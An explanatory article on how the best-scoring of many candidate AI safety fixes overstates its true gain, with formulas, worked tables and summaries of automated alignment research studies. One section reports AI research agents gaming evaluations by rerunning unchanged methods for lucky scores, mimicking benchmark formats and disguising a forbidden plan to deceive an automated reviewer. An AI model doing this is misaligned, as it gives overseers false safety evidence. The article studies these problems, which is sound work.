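# When selection among many candidate safety fixes is large enough to change alignment decisions

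## Why the best-scoring safety fix tends to be worse than it looks

AI developers try to correct unwanted behaviour in language models, such as lying under pressure or complying with harmful requests, by changing how they train or prompt the model. Many changes might work, so a developer usually tries several, scores each on a test of the behaviour, and keeps the one that scores best. The developer then uses that same score to estimate how much the fix helps. On average this estimate is too high, and the error tends to grow with the number of fixes tried.

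If a developer scores 150 proposed fixes for deception on the same 200 test items and adopts the top one, its score will tend to be too high because it is the maximum of many noisy evaluations. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) point out that their own top scores are "biased upwards" for this reason in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They ran searches of about this size with automated alignment researchers (AARs), AI agents that propose, train and test alignment methods in a loop. On each attempt, an AAR trained a small open-weight model for about half an hour and got a score from a separate evaluator. The winner for a given failure was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. The benchmarks averaged about 200 items each, though an AAR's score combined three to five benchmarks.

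Each of the 150 proposals is a *candidate*, meaning a training method, dataset or prompt that the developer scores and may adopt. The *incumbent* is the model or method now in use, which a candidate would replace. The *search volume*, K, is the number of candidates the developer scores before choosing, here 150. The *selection set* is the 200 items whose scores decide the choice. A candidate's *measured gain* is its improvement over the incumbent on those items. Its *true gain*, which nobody observes, is the improvement it would show on an unlimited supply of new items of the same kind. The *selection shortfall* is the expected amount by which the chosen candidate's measured gain exceeds its true gain.

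### Luck without bias

It is tempting to think that a fair test protects against all this. It doesn't, and two candidates are enough to see why. Let both pass 60% of an unlimited supply of items, exactly as the incumbent does, so that both have a true gain of zero. On a finite test each one scores either 57% or 63%, with even odds. Neither score has any bias, since each averages 60%. But the developer keeps the higher one. One time in four both candidates come out low and the winner shows 57%; the other three times it shows 63%. The winner therefore averages 61.5%, and the developer believes in an improvement of 1.5 points that does not exist. (The percentages are illustrative. The set-up follows an example by Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, reprints.)

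The overstatement grows with the number of candidates. Smith and Winkler also considered the case where all options have the same true value and the estimates scatter around it in a bell curve. In their figures, as reproduced by Ben-Haim, the best of three overstates its value by 0.85 standard deviations on average, the best of four by 1.03 and the best of ten by 1.54. The figures below for a safety test were calculated for this reference. With 200 items and a pass rate of 60%, one standard deviation is about 3.5 percentage points. If the candidates' errors were independent and the developer knew the incumbent's pass rate exactly, the best of ten candidates with no real effect would look about 5 points better than the incumbent, and the best of 150 about 9 points better.

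Nine points of luck can look even larger in other units. Chen and colleagues report *headroom closed*, the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that a candidate closes. If the untrained model is the incumbent and scores 60%, the gap is 40 points, and nine points of luck would count as closing nearly a quarter of it. Luck is less likely to inflate their overall score, which is the geometric mean of the headroom closed on each benchmark. That mean drops to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so luck would have to raise the scores on all of them at once.

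The result follows from choosing the candidate with the highest score, so it doesn't require a bell curve. The winner's score is at least as high as the truly best candidate's, or the developer would have picked that one. The winner's true value is no higher than the truly best candidate's. So the winner's score overstates its true value by at least as much as the truly best candidate's score does, and that candidate's overstatement averages zero when the scores are unbiased. The average shortfall is therefore at least zero.

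Two things shrink this shortfall. Candidates tested on the same 200 items share some of their luck, because an easy batch raises every score. If the two candidates above always scored high or low together, the winner would average exactly 60% and there would be no shortfall. Real differences between candidates also help, since a candidate that is far ahead needs no luck to win. But with three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the expected overstatement only falls from 0.85 standard deviations to 0.54. Smith and Winkler originally reported the second figure as 0.22, and in a correction to their article (2007) they attributed the mistake to an error in their simulation.

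A winner with a true gain of zero or less is a *spurious improvement*. How often a search produces one depends on the quality of its candidates, and in some searches most candidates are bad. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had small language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions for classification and maths tasks, and scored the rewrites on 600 items not used to choose between them. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites, depending on the setting, were better than the instruction they would have replaced. These were not safety tasks, and the share of useful candidates among alignment fixes may well be different.

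Decision analysts knew about the problem long before anyone applied it to language models. In 1984 J. R. Harrison and James March described "postdecision surprise", the difference between a choice's actual value and its estimated value. Smith and Winkler named the systematic disappointment in *The Optimizer’s Curse* (2006) and complained that their own field hardly appreciated it. Their paper cites a 1971 article on competitive bidding and a 1974 note on inflated revenue estimates for capital projects. The idea reached AI alignment separately, through Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits the law into four mechanisms. The one they consider most fundamental, regressional Goodhart, is the same effect as the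 optimizer's curse. If a measure equals the goal plus noise, then selecting for a high measure also selects for noise.

### Chance error, the transfer gap and gaming

A winner can disappoint for reasons other than luck, and it pays to keep them apart because they call for different remedies.

Chance error is the luck described so far, and it shows up as soon as the developer tests the winner on new items of the same kind. In Hu and Tang's loops, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on the items used to choose among rewrites than on held-out items when the loop used 16 items, and 1 to 5 points higher when it used 256. The loops used the same items in every round, so luck from several rounds could add up. The direct remedy is a *fresh evaluation*, a test on items that played no part in choosing the candidate. Where possible, it should also use new training seeds, since a method's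 score can also come from one lucky training run.

In theory, an easier remedy is to lower the winning score. Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior expectation of how good such options usually are, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest kind to beat because this correction is available. Ben-Haim asks where the prior would come from, which is a fair question for alignment fixes because a developer needs some record of how earlier candidates really performed.

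New items do not reduce the *transfer gap*, the part of a true gain on one test that disappears on a different test of the same failure or in deployment. Suppose an AI judge grades an honesty benchmark and tends to mark hedged answers as honest. A candidate fix that trains the model to hedge will gain as much on 20,000 items as on 200. This gain is true by the definition above, even though it comes from more hedging rather than more honesty.

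The clearest demonstration comes from research on refugee resettlement. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) ran a simulation in which no rule for assigning refugees to cities could beat random assignment. The usual evaluation method, which fills in unobserved outcomes with a model's predictions, still produced estimated employment gains of around 60%. Many researchers in that field defend their results by choosing a rule on one half of the data and evaluating it on the other, but Bastani and colleagues show that this is not enough when the predictive model is biased. A safety benchmark scored by a biased judge has much the same problem.

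Only a different test can expose a transfer gap, and how different it should be is a matter of judgement. Chen and colleagues gave each failure a benchmark that the AARs never saw, in most cases from another domain or with new scenarios, but they deliberately kept the underlying mechanism the same. They argue that a model that lies under pressure fails differently from one that lies on instruction, so a fix for one need not work on the other. This is a reasonable way to test whether a method generalises, but a fix can pass the held-out test without reducing a related form of deception.

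Manheim and Garrabrant's categories don't match this division. Their "noise" includes both the luck of the draw and any fixed quirk of a test that is unrelated to the goal, and adding new items doesn't remove such a quirk. Two of their other mechanisms mostly produce transfer gaps. In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes a system into conditions where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, someone acts on a feature that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a good example of causal Goodhart. Longer answers are often better because length and quality both come from having more to say, but choosing for length produces longer answers that are no better.

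Whether heavy selection is then useless or harmful depends on how large the rare errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that when the discrepancy between measure and goal has a long tail, increasing the measure can reduce the goal. The chance error in an average of 200 pass-or-fail items has no such tail, but there is no guarantee that the same is true of the difference between a benchmark and deployment.

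The remaining cause is deliberate gaming by the agent that runs the search, which Manheim and Garrabrant classify as adversarial Goodhart. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* could set this aside because the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate a measure. Four years later, Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 AAR attempts as cheating. In 26 of them, the agent reran an unchanged method in the hope that noise would raise its score, a tactic described in one transcript as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In other attempts, the agent built training data to imitate the benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan to deceive the automated reviewer.

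An agent that re-runs a test this way is seeking a favorable chance error, which fresh items will catch. Imitating a benchmark's format may produce a misleading gain that only a different test will expose. Neither kind of retest would show the developer how the agent got its score, so a person or monitoring system has to read the code and transcripts and keep the test data out of the agent's reach. The retests are needed even when agents are honest. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) distinguishes sabotage by a scheming agent from "undetected systematic errors", where the research looks compelling but is wrong without anyone intending it. A fix that scores best by luck and is never retested would be a small, ordinary example of such an error.

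### When an overstatement matters

A fix that is somewhat less good than its score may still be the best one available, so a developer who adopts it has not necessarily made a mistake. The overstatement matters when the developer would have chosen differently had they known the true gain. The shortfall therefore always needs to be compared with the *margin*, the distance between a measured safety result and the value at which the decision would change.

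The most common decision is whether to replace the current fix. Switching is worthwhile only if the true gain is above zero, or above a slightly higher threshold, since switching usually has drawbacks. If the true gain is nine points lower than the measured gain, a winner measured at 25 points is still clearly worth adopting, but one measured at nine points is not. A fix that doesn't improve safety can also do harm elsewhere. Chen and colleagues estimate that their check for lost capabilities could miss a drop of around ten points on a benchmark.

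Releasing a model is different because the model has to meet a threshold, regardless of how it compares with the model it replaces. Many leading AI companies have adopted frontier safety policies, which are protocols for keeping the risks of their most advanced models at an acceptable level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such policies. Suppose a developer will release a model only if it passes 65% of the deception items. The winner from the opening case, with a measured score of 69% and a true score of 60%, would be released when it should not be. If the threshold were 50%, the same nine points of luck would not change the decision.

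The remaining decision is whether to accept a claim in a safety case. A safety case is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and safety researchers have since proposed it for advanced AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into an objective (the system is safe enough), an argument, the evidence for it, and a scope (the conditions under which the argument holds).

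A safety case that cites a benchmark score as evidence has to explain why the score is relevant and sufficient. Sufficiency is hard to judge without knowing how many candidates the developer scored before choosing this one. A transfer gap is a problem of scope, because the case uses a result from one benchmark to support claims about actual use. How much selection or a transfer gap weakens the case depends on the wording of the claim. A developer might cite the winner's nine-point gain as evidence that training reduced deception by at least five points. If the true gain is zero, that claim is false, and any part of the argument that relies on it loses its support. The weaker claim that training did not make deception worse would still be true.

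## How much the winning score overstates the true gain

The selection shortfall depends on how noisy the scores are, how much the candidates really differ and how many of them the developer tries. If the noise and the true gains both follow a bell curve, a developer with rough values for all three can estimate the shortfall with a short formula before starting a search. Hu and Tang prove a version of this formula for loops in which a model rewrites its own instructions. When they compared it with results from such loops, it predicted the shortfall well on average but badly in some individual cases.

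### Deriving the formula

Suppose the candidates' true gains are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s. The test adds an error to each true gain. These errors are independent of one another and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation e. The measured gains are then also normal, with variance σ² = s² + e². For example, if the standard deviation is 4 points for the true gains and 3 points for the errors, it is 5 points for the measured gains.

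The developer keeps the highest of K measured gains. Let κ(K) be the average of the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. The winner's measured gain then averages μ + σκ(K). For 150 candidates, κ is about 2.65, so in the example the winner's measured gain is about 13 points above the average candidate's.

Only part of that lead is real. The share of the variance in measured gains that comes from real differences is h² = s²/σ², which is 16/25 or 0.64 in the example. When a candidate measures ten points above average, the best guess is that 6.4 of those points are real and 3.6 are luck. The same holds for the winner, because the developer chose it from the scores and nothing else. (Animal breeders use the same ratio to predict how much of the advantage of selected parents will show up in their offspring.) The winner's true gain is therefore μ + h²σκ(K) on average. Subtracting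 this from its measured gain leaves the shortfall:

**shortfall = (1 − h²) · σ · κ(K) = e² / √(s² + e²) · κ(K)**

In the example that is 0.36 × 5 × 2.65, or 4.8 points.

The overstatement doesn't depend on the average quality μ, so it is as large in a search among bad candidates as in a search among good ones, although the search among bad candidates is far more likely to end with a fix that doesn't work. The number of candidates affects only κ, so luck makes up the same share of the winner's lead however long the search goes on. A longer search is therefore not harmful in itself, because it raises the winner's true gain along with the overstatement as long as the candidates really differ. If they don't differ, only the overstatement grows.

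### What the shortfall comes to on a 200-item test

The remaining quantity to calculate is κ. The probability that all K draws fall below some value is the probability for one draw raised to the power K, and κ follows from this by integration. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) uses the same fact to prove that the best of several noisy scores is biased upwards.

The size of e depends on how many test results a candidate changes. Hu and Tang compared each rewrite with its incumbent on the same items, and the variance of the difference ran from about 0.03 to 0.2 per item. If a candidate has no true gain, this variance is the share of items on which it and the incumbent get different results. At the upper end, the two will differ on about 40 items of a 200-item test, and each of those items is equally likely to favor either one. The net difference then has a standard deviation of √40, or 6.3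 items, which is 3.2 percentage points. At the lower end, they differ on about six items, and the standard deviation is 1.2 points.

We calculated the figures in this table for this reference. The shortfalls are in percentage points on a 200-item test. In the first three shortfall columns, all candidates are equally good, and in the last, their true gains have a standard deviation of 3 points.

| Candidates (K) | κ(K) | Variance 0.03, independent errors | Variance 0.2, independent errors | Variance 0.2, half of it shared | Variance 0.2, independent errors, true gains differ |
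|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| 150 | 2.65 | 3.2 | 8.4 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.0 | 10.3 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.7 | 12.2 | 8.6 | 8.8 |

The earlier deception example gave nine points of luck, slightly more than the 8.4 points here, because it used the variance of a single pass rate (0.24 at a pass rate of 60%) rather than the variance of a paired difference.

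More than half of the shortfall at 150 candidates is already present at ten, and going from 150 to 10,000 adds less than four points even in the noisiest column. The shortfall grows slowly because the tail of a normal distribution thins out very quickly. About one draw in 1,000 exceeds 3.1 standard deviations and one in 10,000 exceeds 3.7, so ten times as many draws raise the expected maximum by only about 0.6 standard deviations. A common rule of thumb estimates κ as the square root of 2 ln K, which has the right shape but is too high. Hu and Tang point out that it gives 1.67 for four candidates, where the correct value is 1.03, and even at 10,000 candidates it gives 4.29 instead of 3.85.

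The shortfall grows slowly with the number of candidates, so one more day of searching would add little to it. For the same reason, cutting the number of candidates from 150 to ten would remove only 3.5 of the 8.4 points. Adding test items works better. If the candidates are equally good, four times as many items halve the shortfall, so an 800-item test would bring it down to 4.2 points. If the candidates differ a lot, extra items help even more, because the shortfall is then nearly inversely proportional to the number of items.

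The values of κ have experimental support. *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (2023) examines choosing among statistical models by cross-validation, which scores a model on data not used to fit it. In one experiment, none of the K models was truly better than a baseline. Over 100 repetitions for each K, the best observed score closely matched the value expected from the maximum of K normal draws.

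### Shared errors, similar candidates and heavy tails

Every candidate's gain is measured against the same incumbent score. If the incumbent happens to do badly on these 200 items, every candidate looks good by comparison. This shared error doesn't affect which candidate wins, and it averages out to zero across many searches, so the formula should include only the candidate-specific error.

The part of the error that all candidates share made up 44 to 60% of the error variance in Hu and Tang's runs. For 150 equally good candidates and a per-item variance of 0.2, calculations made for this reference show that this reduces the shortfall from 8.4 points to between 5.6 and 6.5. But the shared part still affects the scores. If it is half of the variance, it has a standard deviation of 2.2 points, and a developer who runs one search gets one draw of it. All 150 candidates might look two points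 too good, and the spread of their scores would not reveal it.

Searches also tend to produce many versions of one idea, and the scores of near-copies share luck beyond what comes from comparing them with the same incumbent. Suppose 150 candidates fall into ten families, and the candidates within each family succeed and fail on exactly the same items. The search has then effectively tried ten candidates, and the shortfall is 4.9 points instead of 8.4. For real variants of a training method, the shortfall will lie between these figures. Calculating it from the raw number of attempts therefore gives too high a figure when the attempts resemble one another.

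The spread of true gains matters even more, and it can differ greatly between tasks. When Hu and Tang's 7-billion-parameter model wrote rewrites for sorting questions by type, the true gains in one round had a standard deviation of 7.1 points. For sorting messages from bank customers, the same model's was 0.6. Hu and Tang's searches were smaller and used other test sizes, so this reference calculated what each spread would produce in a search over 150 candidates, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 3.2 points. In the question task, the winner would score about 21 points above the average candidate, and 17 of those points would be real. In the banking task, it would score 8.5 points above average, of which 0.3 would be real. A developer who looks only at the winning score could easily mistake the banking result for a solid improvement.

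As a safety team gets better at proposing sensible fixes, the fixes may become more similar in quality, so choosing among them would depend more on luck.

Errors have heavy tails when they are usually small but occasionally very large. The error in an average over 200 pass-or-fail items doesn't have heavy tails, but the error from a training method might, if one run in a hundred goes unusually well for reasons that won't repeat. If the errors follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed curve, rescaled to have the same standard deviation as before, the expected maximum of 150 draws rises from 2.65 standard deviations to about 4.2. For 10,000 draws it rises from 3.85 to about 17, and for ten draws it hardly changes. These figures were also calculated for this reference. The slow growth in the table therefore comes from assuming normally distributed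 errors, and a developer shouldn't rely on it without looking at how repeated training runs vary.

By a standard result, the expected maximum of K independent errors with the same distribution is at most (K − 1)/√(2K − 1) standard deviations, or 8.6 for 150 candidates. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) addresses the harder worst case in which the candidates' errors may have different distributions.

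Tails in the true gains cause a different problem. Some of Hu and Tang's rewrites were catastrophic, giving the true gains a long lower tail. A few such failures raise s, and with it h², even if the candidates competing for first place are nearly equal. The formula then understates how much of the winner's lead is luck. *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* describes a partial remedy, which is to estimate the spread of the scores from the upper half only, because those scores determine the maximum.

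### A loop in which nothing improves

Many searches go step by step, replacing the incumbent whenever a candidate scores higher, rather than scoring all the candidates and picking one at the end. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) work out what such a loop would report if every candidate were exactly as good as the starting system.

The loop accepts a candidate only if it scores higher than the starting system and every earlier candidate. If the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent, every score so far is equally likely to be the highest. The first candidate so has a 1 in 2 chance of being accepted, the second 1 in 3, and the ninety-ninth 1 in 100. These chances add up to an expected 2.9 accepted changes for 25 candidates, 4.2 for 99 and 6.5 for 1,000.

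The loop accepts a change only if it raises the score, so the reported gain can never be negative. On average, the gain equals the standard deviation of one system's score times κ(K + 1), where the added 1 counts the starting system. For 99 candidates, κ(100) is 2.51. On the 200-item test above, if the difference between two systems has a per-item variance of 0.2, one system's score has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. The loop would then report a gain of 5.6 points (calculated for this reference), although the true gain would be zero.

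Such a loop would also look like a real search while it ran. Of the 4.2 expected improvements, two come in the first ten attempts and the rest become steadily rarer. Real searches usually show the same quick early progress followed by diminishing returns.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe their result as "a reference point rather than a bound". Real candidates tested on the same items have correlated errors, and if the correlation were perfect, the loop would accept nothing. Requiring a minimum improvement also reduces the number of accepted changes. Chen, Zhu and Zheng suggest running the null loop with shuffled feedback, or with proposals that cannot help, to measure the spurious gain directly. Adding this control to a search for alignment fixes would take few extra resources, but only 17 of the 90 self-improvement studies in their survey reported a control of this general kind.

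Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, measured a simpler null. They tested an untrained model with 8 billion parameters twice on the same 200 maths problems, using settings that should give the same answer every time. On the second pass, the model solved six problems it had failed before and failed nine it had solved. Most of the changes came from the way a server processes many requests together. When they sent the requests one at a time, changed results in a similar comparison fell from 16 to 4.

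A model whose results change on 7.5% of items when it is rerun is within the range of variances Hu and Tang saw between different instructions. If each rerun were independent, the best of 150 reruns of this unchanged model would score about 3.6 points above its first run, according to a calculation for this reference. An agent could gain that much by resubmitting an unchanged method and keeping the best score. Drawing many answers per problem removes most of this gain. When the model answered each of 200 problems 128 times, and a problem counted as solved if the model usually got it right, only one problem's result changed. Drawing more answers does not reduce the luck in which 200 problems are in the test.

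### Checking the theory against real searches

Hu and Tang's main study can be used to test the theory on complete searches. In each of 20 rounds, a small Qwen model received its current instruction and four of its own mistakes, and wrote four new versions. The loop kept the best new version if it scored higher than the current instruction on the 16, 64 or 256 items used for selection. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 intents (Banking77) and solving grade-school maths problems (GSM8K).

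They wrote down their hypotheses before starting and ran each condition with eight random seeds. The table gives their results for loops that accepted any measured improvement. The "overstatement" is the final instruction's score on the selection set minus its score on the 600 held-out items, in percentage points.

| Model and task | Overstatement, 16 items | Overstatement, 64 items | Overstatement, 256 items | True gain, 16 items | True gain, 256 items |
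|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The drop in the shortfall from 16 to 256 items was statistically significant in three settings and narrowly missed significance on Banking77 (p = 0.058). Sixteen times as many items should cut the shortfall by a factor of 4 if the candidates are equally good, and by up to 16 if they differ a lot. It fell by a factor of between 4 and 13, roughly as expected. The comparison is loose because the loops reused their items, while the formula assumes a fresh set for each choice.

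The selected instructions were sometimes real improvements even when the score greatly overstated the gain. On TREC, the loops with 16 items found instructions that were truly about 14 points better. On Banking77, however, true accuracy fell slightly even though the selection score rose by 12.5 points. A developer could not have distinguished these cases from the score alone.

For a cleaner test, Hu and Tang used rewrites whose held-out results they already knew. In each round, they chose the rewrite that scored best on a random part of the held-out items, then measured how much of its lead remained on the rest. Across nine settings with 8 to 256 selection items, the normal model's prediction of the remaining share was off by 0.064 on average. Using the actual distribution of true gains reduced the error to 0.034. With 16 items, only 1 to 51% of the winner's lead was real, depending on the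 setting.

A loop can also estimate h² from its own records by subtracting the noise from the spread of the measured gains. At 16 items, correcting the winners' leads with this estimate brought their average to within 0.6 points of the held-out figure, compared with 5.0 points without the correction. The correction was less reliable for the gain of a whole run. It removed most of the average bias but left a typical error of 10.7 points, and scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused items did better.

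#### When the winner must also beat the incumbent

The formula describes the top-scoring candidate whether or not the developer adopts it. In practice, a developer adopts it only if it measures better than the incumbent, which further favors lucky scores. This matters even with a single candidate. Suppose its true gain is −e, meaning that it is harmful by one standard deviation of the test error. Its score is unbiased, so the overstatement averages zero across all possible test results. But when the candidate appears to be an improvement, Hu and Tang calculate that its score overstates the true gain by 1.53e on average, or nearly five points if the error is 3.2 points.

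For changes accepted in the first round with 16 items, Hu and Tang predicted an average overstatement of 6.0 points without the filter and 9.0 with it, and observed 9.1. With 64 items they predicted 3.8 points and observed 3.2, and with 256 items they predicted 1.3 and observed 0.1. They took their assumptions about true gains from a separate pilot and fixed them before the runs, so the agreement isn't the result of fitting the model to the same data. However, they chose this particular comparison after the runs.

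The theory predicts the average overstatement better than the overstatement in individual settings. With 16 items, scores for the 1.5B model's accepted changes overstated the gains by 1.9 points on TREC, where the prediction was 5.9, and by 12.9 points on Banking77, where it was 7.0. These figures come from six and four accepted changes, respectively, so chance could account for much of the difference. But a developer judging a single search can't average over several settings, and an error of four to six points in the predicted overstatement could easily be larger than the gain being judged.

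In later rounds, the formula for fresh items consistently predicted too much overstatement. With 16 items, changes that replaced an already selected incumbent overstated their gains by 5.2 points, while the formula gave 9.7. A likely reason is that luck had already inflated the incumbent's score, so part of a candidate's own luck only offset the incumbent's. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism "lock-in" but did not isolate it experimentally. The overstatement of the whole run still grew, from 7.6 points in the first three rounds to 13.6 in the last ten.

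#### Two widely used optimisers

Hu and Tang also tested two existing tools for improving prompts. GEPA rewrites an instruction after examining its failures, and returns the version with the best score on a validation set (its selection set). MIPROv2 writes a list of instructions in advance and searches it. These tests used newer Qwen models than the main study did. The table compares how much the reported gain overstates the true gain with the value the formula gives, in percentage points. In every row, the tool started from a one-sentence instruction.

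| Optimiser and task | Validation items | Observed overstatement | Predicted overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 26.5 | 14.1 |
| GEPA, TREC | 64 | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| GEPA, TREC | 256 | −1.9 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 18.8 | 12.6 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 64 | 10.0 | 5.5 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 256 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | 5.5 | 9.0 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 256 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
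| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 256 | 2.4 | 1.9 |

The formula gets the pattern right, but for GEPA with 16 items the true overstatement was between one and a half times and nearly twice the prediction. Hu and Tang point out that GEPA's pool of candidates has already been shaped by selection on the validation set, which the formula leaves out. An AI agent that builds each proposal on its earlier high scorers searches in the same way, so the formula may well predict too small an overstatement there too.

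With MIPROv2 on TREC and 16 items, the error was in the opposite direction. Sixteen items allow only 17 possible scores, and in some runs six to nine candidates tied for first place, but a smooth bell curve doesn't account for ties.

Part of the difference between GEPA's rows comes from the length of the search. Testing a candidate on a smaller validation set takes less compute, so within the same budget GEPA collected 91 candidates with 16 items and only 9 with 256. The extra candidates raise κ from about 1.5 to 2.5 (calculated for this reference), while the smaller test makes the error four times as large. The number of items therefore matters more than the number of candidates here, as it did in the 200-item example.

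The overstatement was larger when the search started from an instruction that was already good. GEPA with 16 items reported a 25-point improvement on both tasks, but the true improvements were 1.6 and 4.1 points. MIPROv2 on Banking77, starting from the simple instruction, returned programs that were on average 1.6 points worse than the original, although their validation scores implied a 5-point gain. The size of that loss is uncertain because there were only five seeds.

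#### From capability tasks to safety tests

These tasks all measure capability, not safety properties such as honesty or refusal of harmful requests, and the candidates were instructions rather than training methods. The derivation doesn't depend on what the items test, but its inputs may be quite different for a safety test. Retraining a model adds variation between runs that rewriting a prompt does not, and an AI judge adds more if it grades the same answer differently on different days. Hu and Tang expect any such extra noise to increase the overstatement if it is specific to each candidate and the spread of true gains stays the same. Alignment fixes might also differ more in quality than rewrites of one instruction, which would reduce the overstatement.

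Xu and colleagues included one safety measure in their work on self-training, a test of whether the model still refused requests it should refuse. Self-training appeared to cut refusals by ten points, but the test was too small to establish this, and they list the result among their measurement failures.

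## What automated alignment research runs show about their winners

Hu and Tang studied searches for better instructions on capability tasks. For alignment fixes, the closest evidence comes from two studies that Anthropic published in 2026, in which AI agents proposed and tested the fixes. Both searches produced very high scores, and the researchers then tried winning methods on other tests. Many gains held up at least partly, and some disappeared. Luck seems to explain only a small part of the losses.

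### Ten searches and their winners

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues reported searching for fixes to ten alignment failures, one at a time. For each failure, they picked an open-weight model with 2 to 7 billion parameters that had a lot of room to improve. Five AARs, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours or until their scores stopped rising. Before every attempt, an AAR read a shared leaderboard and wrote up the method it would try. The AARs could see and extend each other's code, so later methods could build on earlier ones that scored well.

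*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), the first version of the study, reports the number of methods and the winning score for each failure.

| Alignment failure | Methods | Headroom closed by the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for what the user wants) | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 151 | 79% |
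| Jailbreaks | 152 | 67% |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% |
| Sycophancy (caving to a user's stated belief) | 221 | 26% |

The counts add up to 1,660, although Chen and colleagues give a total of 1,601 methods. With either total, a typical winner was the best of about 160 methods.

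The revised version drops "reliably" from the title and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. Its abstract adds "largely" to the claim that the methods preserve general capability. It also calls the human researchers' methods "one-shot", because the humans had no chance to revise them. The main figures, including the 82% for deception, are the same in both versions.

Chen and colleagues used separate data for search, validation and testing. During the search, the AARs received scores from three to five benchmarks but never saw the test items. The researchers kept a further benchmark hidden from the AARs for validation. They chose whichever of the leaderboard's leading methods scored highest on it, then audited that method with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and tries to elicit the bad behaviour from the target model over several turns. A judge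 model rates the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. Nobody used Petri scores to choose a method in these ten searches, so selection did not make those scores look better than they should.

The results show that the winners did not succeed by luck alone. On all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark, which no one had yet used to choose among methods. If the winners had no real effect on that benchmark, all ten would beat the untrained model about once in 1,000 tries (calculated for this reference). In the audits, the chosen methods were safer than the untrained models in almost every comparison.

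The tests on larger models are slightly more open to selection bias. Chen and colleagues applied the chosen methods to models up to 4.7 times the original size and scored the results on the same held-out benchmark that had helped to choose the methods. According to a calculation for this reference, when the best of three equally good methods is picked on a 200-item benchmark, luck raises its score on the original model by about 2.7 percentage points. Some of that increase could carry over to the larger models because the items are the same.

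### How much of a winning score could be luck

The headroom figures in the table come from the search benchmarks, so they include any luck that helped a method get selected. Suppose a failure has three search benchmarks of 200 items each, and the untrained model passes half of the items. If a candidate's gain has a variance of 0.2 per item, the upper end of what Hu and Tang observed, the standard error on one benchmark is 3.2 percentage points, or 6.3 points of headroom. For a method that does about equally well on all three benchmarks, the geometric mean is much like an ordinary average, so the standard error of the overall score is about 3.7 points of headroom.

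With these assumptions, the shortfall formula gives the following values for the best of 150 candidates, in points of headroom (calculated for this reference).

| Standard deviation of true gains | Independent errors | Half of the error variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all equally good) | 9.7 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

The ten winners closed 59% of the headroom on average, so luck could account for about a sixth of a typical winning score if all candidates were equally good. That share would be only 3 to 6% if the candidates' true gains had a standard deviation of 10 points.

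Which row applies depends on the spread among methods close to the top, which isn't clear. Scores varied a great deal within each search, which points to the lower rows, but the top methods may have been quite similar. Chen and colleagues found that 98% of the sycophancy methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and that 95% of the power-seeking methods used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Similar methods also share some of their luck, which lowers the shortfall. A shortfall of two to six points seems a reasonable guess for a typical winner, though some winners could be well outside this range.

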